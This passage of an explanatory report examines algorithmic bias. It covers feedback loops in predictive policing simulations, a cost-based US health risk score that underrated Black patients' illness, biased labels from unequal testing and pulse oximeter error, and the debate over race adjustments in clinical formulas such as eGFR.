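*Bias in Algorithms* (2022), by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), tests more complicated set-ups, in which crimes can be easier to see in some areas and residents can be more willing to report them. It uses an imaginary city with some realistic figures. The city has about 200 crimes of a given type a month, and residents report 20% of them, close to the rate in a Barcelona victim survey. A police visit makes officers five times as likely to detect a crime.

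FRA simulated two areas that had equal crime but initially received 20% and 80% of the patrols. When police divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed the same, as in the urn model. When FRA instead used naive Bayes, a basic machine learning method, to make the predictions, it took about 40 weeks for all the patrols to go to the area that had started with 80%. Even when both areas had equal crime and started with equal patrols, naive Bayes eventually sent every patrol to one area because it amplified chance differences in the records. This took from 75 to more than 400 weeks across ten runs, and each area ended up with all the patrols in five of them.

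Some of the errors sent police to the area with less crime. When residents reported nothing, all patrols could end up there if its crimes were easier for officers to see. It could also get most of the patrols if its residents were more than twice as likely to report crimes and the true difference in crime was small.

FRA's larger simulation used 25 areas and an aftershock model like PredPol's. The true crime rate and the visibility of crime were the same everywhere, but five areas started with more recorded crime (50% more according to FRA's main text, twice as much according to its technical annex). Each day, the five areas with the highest predictions received five times as many police as the others. After a simulated year, predicted crime had risen in those five areas and fallen in the rest. The pattern then persisted, apart from random fluctuations, although the true crime rate was still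 equal everywhere.

FRA also ran the model on figures for car theft in Berlin, with past records that matched true crime exactly. Within a year, the model still exaggerated the difference between the worst areas and the others. The same happened with all 138 subdistricts of Berlin and 20 hot spots. Correcting the past records would therefore not have prevented the loop. Part of the exaggeration comes from the patrol policy, which reserves most officers for a fixed number of hot spots and so turns a small difference in rank into a large difference in police presence.

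FRA considered three remedies. The first is more reporting by residents, which weakens the loop, at least if reporting rates are similar across areas. The second is *regularisation*, which limits how extreme the predictions or patrol shares can become. FRA reports some success with it, but a very strict limit would spread patrols almost evenly and make the forecast pointless. The third is the filter proposed by Ensign and colleagues. FRA considers a combination of these measures the most promising but describes their benefits only in general terms, so its simulation is stronger evidence that loops form easily than that any particular remedy would stop them.

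### Data or model

Researchers disagree about whether to blame the data or the model for this kind of error. Akpinar and colleagues found that their Bogotá results did not depend on PredPol's algorithm, which suggests that the data was at fault. A simple moving average of past crimes also predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims rarely called the police.

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, blame feedback loops on the choice of model. PredPol's aftershock model assumes that one crime leads to others, for example because burglars return to streets they know. To test the model when this assumption is false, they scattered crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares, so that no square was riskier than another. The simulated police recorded about 30% of crimes as a baseline,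 and more in squares with high predictions. A feedback loop was visible by the tenth day, and by day 48 the squares had split into a group with heavily recorded crime and a group with much less. A few chance clusters of crime had attracted patrols, which recorded more crime there, and these extra records looked like aftershocks.

Two further tests weaken the case against the model. When Chapman and colleagues reduced the number of extra crimes that patrols recorded, the squares did not separate. When patrols recorded nothing, the algorithm usually identified the crimes as random. Chapman and colleagues conclude that the way police were dispatched caused the feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues object that the last test changed the data but not the model, so it can't show that the model is at fault.

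The disagreement is partly about two different errors. The Bogotá error was there from the first forecast because victims did not report some crimes. In the random-crime simulation, the starting data were fair, and the error grew in a feedback loop as patrols changed the records. Better estimates of unreported crime would help with the Bogotá error but would not stop the loop. Discarding records from heavily patrolled squares could stop it, but the data would still lack crimes whose victims never call the police.

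### Eight scenarios in Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues started their simulation on 1 January 2019 with the crimes that Baltimore police had recorded before then. For the next 300 days, they fed the software only the crimes that simulated officers detected and, in some scenarios, those that residents reported.

Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood. Two officers would therefore detect 75% of crimes there and four would detect 94%, so each extra officer adds fewer records than the last. This should limit a runaway loop more than in the urn model, where doubling the visits doubles the discoveries.

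Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with two versions of an ordinary hot spot map. One used the previous month of data, which is closer to normal police practice. The other used a longer history, starting with a year of data, so that it had the same data as PredPol. The eight scenarios covered every combination of officer numbers (40 or 400), crime data (detected crimes only, or detected and reported crimes) and crime type (all crimes, or aggravated assaults only). They ran each scenario 20 times and averaged the results.

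They measured fairness in four ways. Two compared Black and white neighbourhoods, one by their average share of the police and the other by their share of police relative to their share of crime. The other two used the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to show how unevenly police, or police relative to crime, were spread across all neighbourhoods, regardless of race. The figures in the table are numbers of scenarios out of eight.

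| Measure | PredPol fairest on average | Method that changed fastest in most scenarios | Scenarios in which fairness worsened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racial gap in share of police | 5 | One-month map | PredPol 4, one-month map 2, one-year map 2 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | PredPol | PredPol 6, one-month map 4, one-year map 6 |
| Neighbourhood inequality in police numbers | 6 | PredPol | PredPol 8, one-month map 6, one-year map 3 |
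| Neighbourhood inequality in police relative to crime | 6 | PredPol | PredPol 8, one-month map 6, one-year map 3 |

PredPol was the fairest method on average in most scenarios on each of the four measures. Its fairness also changed fastest on three of them, while the one-month map changed fastest on the racial gap in police share. Speed here means the steepness of the trend in either direction, so a fast change was not always for the worse. The one-year map changed slowest in six scenarios on both measures of neighbourhood inequality, in four on the racial gap in police share, and in three on the racial gap relative to crime.

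PredPol's advantage in accuracy also shrank. On the first day it detected the largest share of crimes in four of the eight scenarios, but on the last day the one-year map did best in six. A police force that plans to use a system for years should therefore worry about how PredPol would perform after day 300. All eight scenarios come from the same city and period, so these counts are weaker evidence than they seem.

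The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the data included. When the data included only aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. The ten neighbourhoods that the methods most often over-policed, meaning that their share of police exceeded their share of crime, were all Black except Downtown. When the data included all crimes, PredPol's patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios, and the neighbourhoods it over-policed were mostly white, such as Mount Vernon and Canton.

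Black neighbourhoods in Baltimore still received more police on average in most of the simulations, though the drift towards white neighbourhoods sometimes narrowed the gap. Semsar and colleagues warn that such an improvement may be temporary, because patrols can keep shifting towards white neighbourhoods after policing becomes equal. The study classified each neighbourhood by its largest racial group, so its results do not show which residents officers would have stopped.

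### What patrols do outside a simulation

Every simulation of a feedback loop has to assume how officers respond to a forecast, and most assume that officers go where the software sends them and record more crime as a result. Real officers may do neither. In Plainfield, for instance, officers seem to have ignored nearly all of PredPol's predictions. Akpinar and colleagues report that officers in the Pittsburgh field experiment on violent crime carried out 20,000 hot spot patrols and made four arrests. So few arrests can hardly start a loop through arrest data, although officers might also record incidents without arresting anyone.

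The urn model and the Baltimore simulation also leave out deterrence, the main reason for sending patrols to hot spots. If patrols prevent crime, recorded crime in those places could fall and the forecasts could move elsewhere, which is the opposite of a runaway loop. Trial results are mixed. Akpinar and colleagues cite an experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no statistical evidence that crime fell in the targeted places. In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, with no sign that it had moved nearby. The Bolivian simulation, *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios*, includes deterrence but assumes that some crime moves to places with fewer patrols.

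Officers' behaviour could also make a feedback loop stronger than the simulations suggest. Semsar and colleagues note that officers who enter a predicted hot spot may be more alert and may judge what they see differently. They might then record more crime per visit, as well as making more visits. The filter that Ensign and colleagues propose would not correct for the increase per visit.

The most direct evidence on race comes from a Los Angeles trial that Brantingham and two colleagues published in 2018. They compared arrests on days when PredPol's algorithm chose the hot spots with arrests on days when police analysts chose them, and found no significant racial difference. Chapman and colleagues point out that the trial covered only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, so the result might not hold for other crimes. The comparison also can't rule out a bias that the algorithm and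 the analysts share. Semsar and colleagues add that the trial did not examine the effects of long use.

Police forces could check their own data for a feedback loop by recording, for each incident, whether an officer discovered it or someone reported it, and whether a forecast had sent the officer there. They could then count how many records in next month's training data exist because of last month's predictions. Applying the filter requires much of the same information, because forces must be able to tell discovered incidents from reported ones and know how often officers visited each area.

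## Health records and spending as a measure of illness

Medical spending understates illness in people who get less care, much as police records understate crime where victims seldom report it. The best-documented case is US software that ranks patients for extra help. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access, rare for outsiders, to the software's inputs, label and scores, and to data on what later happened to the patients.

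### Right about cost, wrong about health

The study followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. For each patient, the software used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending in the coming year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

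At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Blood tests and other measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that the difference in blood sugar control alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

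Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without this gap to see how many places Black patients had lost because of it. They replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's actual health that year, which hospitals can't know in advance, so a real model would probably produce a smaller increase.

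The score was well calibrated as a forecast of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific conditions. The score therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it predicted their costs accurately.

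Suppose that hospitals bill $2,000 a year per chronic condition in Group A and $1,500 in Group B, and that a perfect model selects everyone whose care will cost at least $8,000.

| Chronic conditions | Cost in Group A | Cost in Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | $8,000 (selected) | $6,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 (selected) | $7,500 |
| 6 | $12,000 (selected) | $9,000 (selected) |

Patients in Group A qualify with four conditions, while those in Group B need six because their cut-off is 5.3, even though the model predicts cost without error.

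Comparing average scores would not have exposed the problem at the real hospital either. Black patients had slightly higher scores on average, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th, and higher average costs. But they were also much sicker, averaging 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2, so their scores should have been higher still.

Equally sick Black patients cost less, even though everyone had insurance. Spending on them was lower for specialists and planned surgery but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine why costs differed from their data, but they point to earlier research on two kinds of obstacle. Poorer patients may have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination by doctors or patients' distrust of them. In one experiment, Black patients accepted more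 preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

### Three labels compared

Cost was an understandable choice because the programme was partly meant to save money, the data were easy to get, and the ten most widely used tools of this kind were all judged on how well they predicted cost. To find out how much the choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models with the same method on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. One model predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients whom each model put in the top 3%.

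| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions almost doubled the Black share of the group. It made the model worse at finding expensive patients, but hardly any worse at finding those with avoidable costs. According to evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, these programmes mostly prevent medical crises and do not reduce overall spending. For a hospital that wants to prevent crises, avoidable cost therefore looks like a better label than total cost on every count except finding expensive patients, which the hospital doesn't need to do.

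Doctors could have corrected for the score's bias, since they saw patients' records before deciding whom to enrol. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing randomly among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have produced 26.9%. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but these figures are also consistent with no correction.

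### The manufacturer's trial and what followed

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on a national dataset of 3.7 million commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

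This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, but weaker evidence about patients' care. The new label included health, so a fairer result on a measure of health was to be expected. The trial also did not examine who then got a place or whether they became healthier.

According to Government Technology, the product was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of information besides cost to select patients. The hospital in the study did use other information, since doctors made most of the decisions, but Black patients made up about the same share of those enrolled as they would have if the hospital had used the scores alone.

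In 2019 the researchers were still working with the developer to repair the algorithm, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. There seems to be no published evaluation of a repaired Impact Pro in use, so nobody outside the company can say whether the 84% reduction reached patients.

Developers of some later tools test for racial bias, though not always in a way that would detect this problem. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* describes a model for Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Its developers compared predicted with actual costs in each racial group, a test that Impact Pro would have passed. They also compared how often the model missed emergency visits and hospital stays in each group. This second comparison is more useful because these events are closer to what a care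 programme tries to prevent.

### Illnesses that nobody tested for

A model that predicts diagnoses instead of spending is still affected by unequal care, because patients who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9. Some of their conditions may have gone unrecorded, so even the count of chronic conditions may understate how much sicker they were.

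Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, examine a common way of making labels that turns this into a systematic error. Many models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, take their labels from laboratory tests. Patients without a test count as negative. Developers do this for a practical reason, since a model trained only on tested patients might not work for anyone else. If y is 1 for a patient who has the illness, and t is 1 for a patient whom doctors test, then with a perfectly accurate test the label is

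ỹ = y × t

Ill patients who are never tested appear in the training data as healthy. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have an infection, and doctors test 90 of the infected patients in Group A but only 60 in Group B. The infection rate in the training data would be 9% for Group A and 6% for Group B, although the true rate is 10% in both.

Whether a model learns this false difference depends on its inputs. Chang and colleagues show that if the two groups have the same mix of symptoms and test results, and these carry the same risk in both, the model will perform equally well for each group. In the example, the inputs would not distinguish the groups, so the model would learn a rate of 7.5% for everyone, which is too low by the same amount for both. Real groups usually differ. Their blood pressure or access to care may not be the same, or the same illness may look different,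 as heart attacks often do in women and men. The model can then learn that patients who resemble Group B are rarely ill.

The effect of unequal testing also depends on which group is tested less. In a simplified case where the groups differ only in their inputs, Chang and colleagues prove that testing the lower-risk group less does not make the model rank patients worse in one group than in the other. The danger is in testing the higher-risk group too little. Skipping tests for people who are not ill does not make their labels wrong, because they would have tested negative anyway.

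When the model underestimates a group's risk, its advice can create a feedback loop like the one in policing. Doctors who rely on it order fewer tests for that group and find fewer cases, so the next version of the model is trained on data with more false negatives.

How large are the differences in testing? Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared emergency visits by Black and white adults at hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor, Michigan. They matched visits on age, sex, the patient's main complaint and the nurse's rating of urgency, which left about 94,000 visits in Boston and 142,000 in Ann Arbor. The Boston figures were typical:

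| Test | White patients | Black patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete blood count, before matching | 69.6% | 60.5% |
| Complete blood count, after matching | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Blood culture, after matching | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin, after matching | 17.2% | 19.3% |

Matching removed most of the gap in blood count testing, so much of the raw difference came from age and the reasons for the visit. The remaining gaps were small in percentage points, but Black patients still got about 8% fewer blood cultures, which detect infections in the bloodstream. Doctors tested Black patients more often for troponin, a sign of heart damage, so a model that predicts heart attacks might have the opposite bias from one that predicts sepsis.

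The study could not establish which patients needed a test. The labels are correct if the missing blood cultures would all have been negative, but if doctors overlooked real infections, even a small gap in testing could matter, because many later diagnoses depend on the same few tests. Matching patients on urgency rating may also have hidden some of the difference, since nurses might rate Black patients as less urgent than other equally ill patients, although the results were similar when the rating was left out.

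### Oximeters and skin tone

Even a patient who has had many tests can have a misleading record if the instrument works less well on their skin. The clearest example is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining red and infrared light through a fingertip. The proportions in which blood absorbs the two kinds of light depend on how much oxygen it carries, and the device converts the ratio into a percentage.

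Skin pigment interferes with this calculation. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, an experiment on live pigs, found that pigment makes the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen, so the device responds too weakly when oxygen falls. In *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) attribute the error to light sources that emit a range of wavelengths. They suggest, based on a mathematical model rather than a trial of a finished device, that single-wavelength sources could reduce it.

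Doctors worry most about hidden low oxygen, when the blood has too little oxygen but the oximeter reading looks safe. A study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* looked at patients whose oximeters showed 92% to 96%. According to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients.

That study compared racial groups, which are a poor guide to skin tone. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, instead used a handheld light meter to measure the skin tone of 903 patients on ventilators in 24 English intensive care units. Staff took readings from five fingertip oximeter models that the National Health Service had given to people with covid-19 to use at home, and immediately drew arterial blood to measure the true oxygen level. This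 produced 11,018 pairs of measurements.

Readings were on average only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, but the effect on decisions was much larger. Patients at home were supposed to seek medical help if the device showed 94% or less. When the true level was 92% or lower, the device still showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin, depending on the device model.

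A one-point error can do this because many patients are close to the threshold. If two typical patients both have a true level of 92%, but the device reads 94% for the one with light skin and 95% for the one with dark skin, the first calls a doctor and the second stays at home. False alarms, by contrast, were less common for patients with darker skin. Martin and colleagues tested the devices on critically ill people in hospital, not on patients at home, who may have steadier blood flow but make more mistakes using the devices.

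*Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out that these readings also end up in the records that developers use for training. An inflated reading used as an input makes a patient look healthier than they are. The problem is worse when the reading is used as a label, because a model trained to predict when oxygen will fall below 92% would learn to classify the dangerous episodes the oximeter missed as safe. Adjusting readings by recorded race would be a crude fix, since skin tone varies widely within every racial group and race terms in medical formulas have problems of their own.

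US regulators have moved slowly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned about the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeters in 2021, held expert meetings in 2022 and 2024, and issued draft guidance for manufacturers in January 2025, according to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters*. The draft recommends assessing test subjects' skin tone both by eye (for instance, with the Monk Skin Tone Scale, a colour chart) and with an instrument, Healio (2025) reports. If a device performs comparably across skin tones, its maker could say so on the label. The FDA also wants makers to test oximeters already on the market and plans to publish a list of those that pass, according to MedTech Dive.

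None of this is in force. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is a draft marked "Not for implementation", and even the final version would contain only non-binding recommendations. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed guidance on oximeters as under construction. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency moved the final version up to its second tier of priorities for the coming year. Guidance from 2013 applies until the final version is issued. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises a commentary by Michael Lipnick and colleagues, who consider the draft a great step forward but warn that it could have unintended harmful effects without refinement.

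### When a proxy is good enough

Almost every medical label is a proxy, so rejecting all proxies would leave almost no models. For fairness between groups, a proxy can be imprecise as long as equally ill people get the same label on average, whichever group they belong to. A label with large but purely random errors would meet this condition. Spending did not, because it differed by an average of $1,801 a year between equally ill people in different groups.

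Whether a model that predicts cost is biased also depends on its use. An insurer deciding how much money to set aside next year should predict cost, because that is the quantity it needs. The same model becomes biased when a hospital uses it to decide who is sickest.

High accuracy does not show that a label was well chosen. Obermeyer and colleagues compared models trained on different labels, and all of them looked reasonable by the usual measures. A better warning sign was how much the selected group of patients changed with the label. Developers can check for this before any patients are affected by training models on two or three plausible labels and comparing whom they select. A large difference does not show which label is right, but it means the choice needs a medical justification.

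When a model predicts a poor proxy for illness, such as spending, an input that improves its predictions can also do harm. If two patients have the same diagnoses but one cost $12,000 last year and the other $6,000, the first will probably cost more next year as well, perhaps because a good specialist works nearby. Adding past costs to the model then improves its forecast of spending, but it ranks the patient with better access higher without any evidence of greater need.

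Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, work out when it is better to leave an input out. Let Y be the target, Y′ the label, X the inputs already in the model and Z the additional input. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, dropping Z reduces the average squared error in predicting Y whenever

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] is zero, or has the opposite sign to E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

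The model should exclude Z if, among otherwise similar patients, Z is associated with higher bills but not with worse health. When the label differs from the target only by independent random error, the usual advice to include more information generally holds.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on an artificial version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They compared two models that predicted cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past costs, age, sex and race. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, however many places the programme had, and it selected more Black patients. Because past costs and the demographic inputs were removed together, the result does not show how much each contributed.

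The rule is hard to apply because it requires some knowledge of Y, which developers lack. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the target properly for a small sample, even one too small to train a model on. If that is impossible, developers can simulate the target under a range of assumptions and check whether they would still choose the same inputs.

Small samples may also be enough to choose between labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a measure based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Its developers used it to compare three labels (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions) in a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, and report that it identified the least biased one. The answer was already known in this case, and it is less clear how well the method would work on a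 new problem.

All such checks need a measure of illness that does not depend on the same unequal care. Reviewing existing charts would not help with an infection that no doctor tested for. A hospital could offer the test to a random sample of patients, whether or not a doctor had ordered it, and compare the results with the labels in each group. This would cost money and some patients would refuse, but it could find infections missing from health records, much as Bogotá's victim survey found crimes missing from police records.

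## Whether race should be an input

Some medical formulas include a *race adjustment*, a term that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race. Until recently, two Americans with identical blood tests could get different estimates of kidney function because one of them was Black. Many US hospitals have since dropped such adjustments, but researchers have found that some models become less accurate for minority patients without them.

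### The kidney formula

Doctors judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate, which is how fast the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly is cumbersome, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. This estimate is called the eGFR, and a lower number means worse kidney function.

The people who developed the formulas found that Black participants had more creatinine on average than others with the same measured filtration rate, so they multiplied Black patients' results by a fixed number. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, give this number as 1.210 in an early formula and 1.159 in its successor, which dates from 2009. A formula without race replaced them in 2021. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* sets it out:

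eGFR = 142 × min(C/κ, 1)^α × max(C/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

- C is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre.
- κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men.
- α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men.
- min and max mean the smaller and the larger of the two values in brackets.

In someone with failing kidneys, C is well above κ, so the min term equals 1 and the estimate depends on C only through the max term. The 2009 formula has the same form, but its constants differ slightly and it multiplies the result by 1.159 for Black patients.

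US patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis. Two men aged 55, one Black and one not, might both have a creatinine level of 3.6.

| | Black man | Other man |
| --- | --- | --- |
| eGFR, 2009 formula | 20.8 | 17.9 |
| eGFR, 2021 formula | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Creatinine needed to qualify, 2009 formula | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Creatinine needed to qualify, 2021 formula | 3.5 | 3.5 |

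Only the second man qualifies under the old formula, but both men qualify under the new one. However, men who are not Black now have to be slightly sicker than before to qualify.

Deleting the factor of 1.159 would have given both men 17.9. The developers instead refitted all the constants, which is why the new result lies between the two old ones. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* notes that deleting the race term without refitting makes the formula underestimate Black adults' kidney function more. According to the review *CYSTATIN C*, even the refitted formula tends to underestimate kidney function in Black people and slightly overestimate it in everyone else. Doctors can also estimate kidney function from cystatin C, another substance in the blood. These estimates do not need a race term, but the test is relatively expensive and not widely available.

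### Lung tests and births after a caesarean

Vyas and colleagues started a much wider debate with a partial list of 13 race-adjusted tools, for uses ranging from heart surgery to cancer screening. Two of these tools show how differently adjusting for race can work.

A lung function test compares the amount of air a patient can breathe out with the amount expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. US machines lowered the expected amount by 10% to 15% for Black patients and 4% to 6% for Asian patients. Suppose a man breathes out 3.1 litres and the unadjusted expected amount is 4 litres. His result is 78% of the expected amount, just below the usual cut-off of 80% for a normal result. If the machine lowers the expected amount to 3.5 litres because he is Black, his result becomes 89% and counts as normal.

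The birth calculator estimated a woman's chance of giving birth vaginally after a previous caesarean. Its formula subtracted 0.671 from the score of a Black woman and 0.680 from that of a Hispanic woman, which roughly halved the estimated odds of success. If a white woman's estimated chance was 70%, an otherwise identical Black woman's was about 54%. A doctor who saw the lower figure might have been less willing to offer the option of a vaginal birth. In 2021, the developers replaced the calculator with a version that doesn't use race or ethnicity.

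### The case for removal

Critics of race adjustment argue that race is a poor stand-in for biology. Vyas and colleagues cite studies that find more genetic variation within racial groups than between them, and they think racial differences in health data often reflect the effects of racism, such as prolonged stress. The categories are also crude. Guidelines did not say whether to adjust the eGFR of a patient with a white mother and a Black father, although the choice changed the result by 16%. The usual explanation for higher creatinine in Black people was that they have more muscle. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) point out in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* that this may not be true of every Black patient, particularly those who are frail or have kidney disease.

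None of this proves the adjustment made eGFR less accurate on average. The data showed a difference in creatinine, even if nobody could explain it, and the formula without race has its own errors. The better objection is that an average correction can be badly wrong for individual patients, and the formula gave doctors no way to identify them.

The next premise is that adjusting for race delays or reduces care. This is almost automatic for the kidney adjustment, because a higher eGFR postpones the day a patient qualifies for the transplant list. With other tools, the effect depends on how doctors use the result. One heart failure score rates Black patients as less likely to die, which could deprive them of specialist care. A heart surgery calculator raises a low-risk patient's estimated chance of dying in a bypass operation from 0.492% to 0.586% if the patient is Black, which could discourage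 surgeons from operating. For the most part, Vyas and colleagues show only that such harm is plausible. Removing an adjustment can also do harm. Defenders of the kidney adjustment warned of overdiagnosis and overtreatment, and doctors use the eGFR to set drug doses, so an estimate that is too low can lead to a dose that is too small.

Finally, critics say the original studies were weak. Developers typically looked for patient characteristics associated with an outcome, found that race was one, and put it in the formula without knowing why. The heart failure score came with no rationale for its race term. A score for kidney stones gave extra points to patients who were not Black, but when other researchers tested it, race did not predict stones. The study behind the birth calculator found that marital status and type of insurance were also associated with success, but the developers left those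 out and kept race and ethnicity. The race factor in the kidney function formula fell from 21% to 16% in a later study with more Black participants, and to 8% in a formula that also used cystatin C. This suggests that the factor partly made up for the limits of creatinine as a measure.

Vyas and colleagues would assess each race adjustment individually rather than ban them all. They ask whether the adjustment rests on robust evidence, whether a plausible causal mechanism explains the racial difference, and whether using it would relieve or worsen inequality. Several cancer models pass on some of these questions and fail on others.

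### The case for keeping race in some models

Ziad Obermeyer, who exposed the bias in the care score, also co-wrote one of the main arguments for keeping race as an input. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, start from the fact that medical records are less complete for some groups. A family history of bowel cancer is a warning sign, but some people don't know their relatives' medical history, and some doctors don't ask. If "no family history" in one group's records often means the history is unknown, it should reassure doctors less about patients in that group. A model can allow for this only if the patient's group is one of its inputs.

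One study used data on 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history of bowel cancer (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know, even though a slightly higher share of them developed the disease within ten years. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but made no difference among Black participants.

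A model without race gave family history the same intermediate weight for everyone, raising the odds by 26%. It underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white ones. A model that included race and could weight family history differently in each group was better calibrated for both. Black people made up 74.4% of the half of participants it rated at highest risk, compared with 66.1% for the model without race. Removing race from such a tool could therefore mean fewer Black patients get screened.

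Missing family histories probably don't explain the whole result. Suppose a family history doubles a person's risk from 1% to 2%, 10% of people have one, and half of those don't report it. The people who report none then have an average risk of 1.05%, so a reported history still nearly doubles the risk. It would lose all its value only if many reports were also wrong or chance played a part. The estimate for Black participants is compatible with a reported history being linked to anything from 28% lower odds of cancer to 29% higher. Black participants who reported no family history also had 38% higher odds of cancer than similar white participants, which Zink and colleagues attribute to several causes, including differences in screening and access to care. The race term probably helped mainly by capturing this higher overall risk, and it barely improved predictions of which Black participants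 would get cancer.

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, used the records of 4,230 patients who had had surgery for bowel cancer to predict whether it would return within three years. All were treated by one health system in southern California. The cancer returned in 9.5% of white patients and 12.5% to 13.8% of patients in the other groups. The table compares a model without race with one that included it, when doctors flag everyone whose predicted risk is at least 5%.

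| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False negative rate, without race | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| False negative rate, with race | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate, without race | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate, with race | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures, but their figures are mixed. The model missed about 7% of recurrences with or without race. Adding race moved some of the misses from minority patients to white patients, and gave minority patients more false alarms. On a combined measure of benefit and harm, the model with race did better for Hispanic and Asian patients, but the one without it did better for Black and white patients. The numbers are also small, and the improvement for Hispanic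 patients, from 12.0% to 9.2%, amounts to three or four people.

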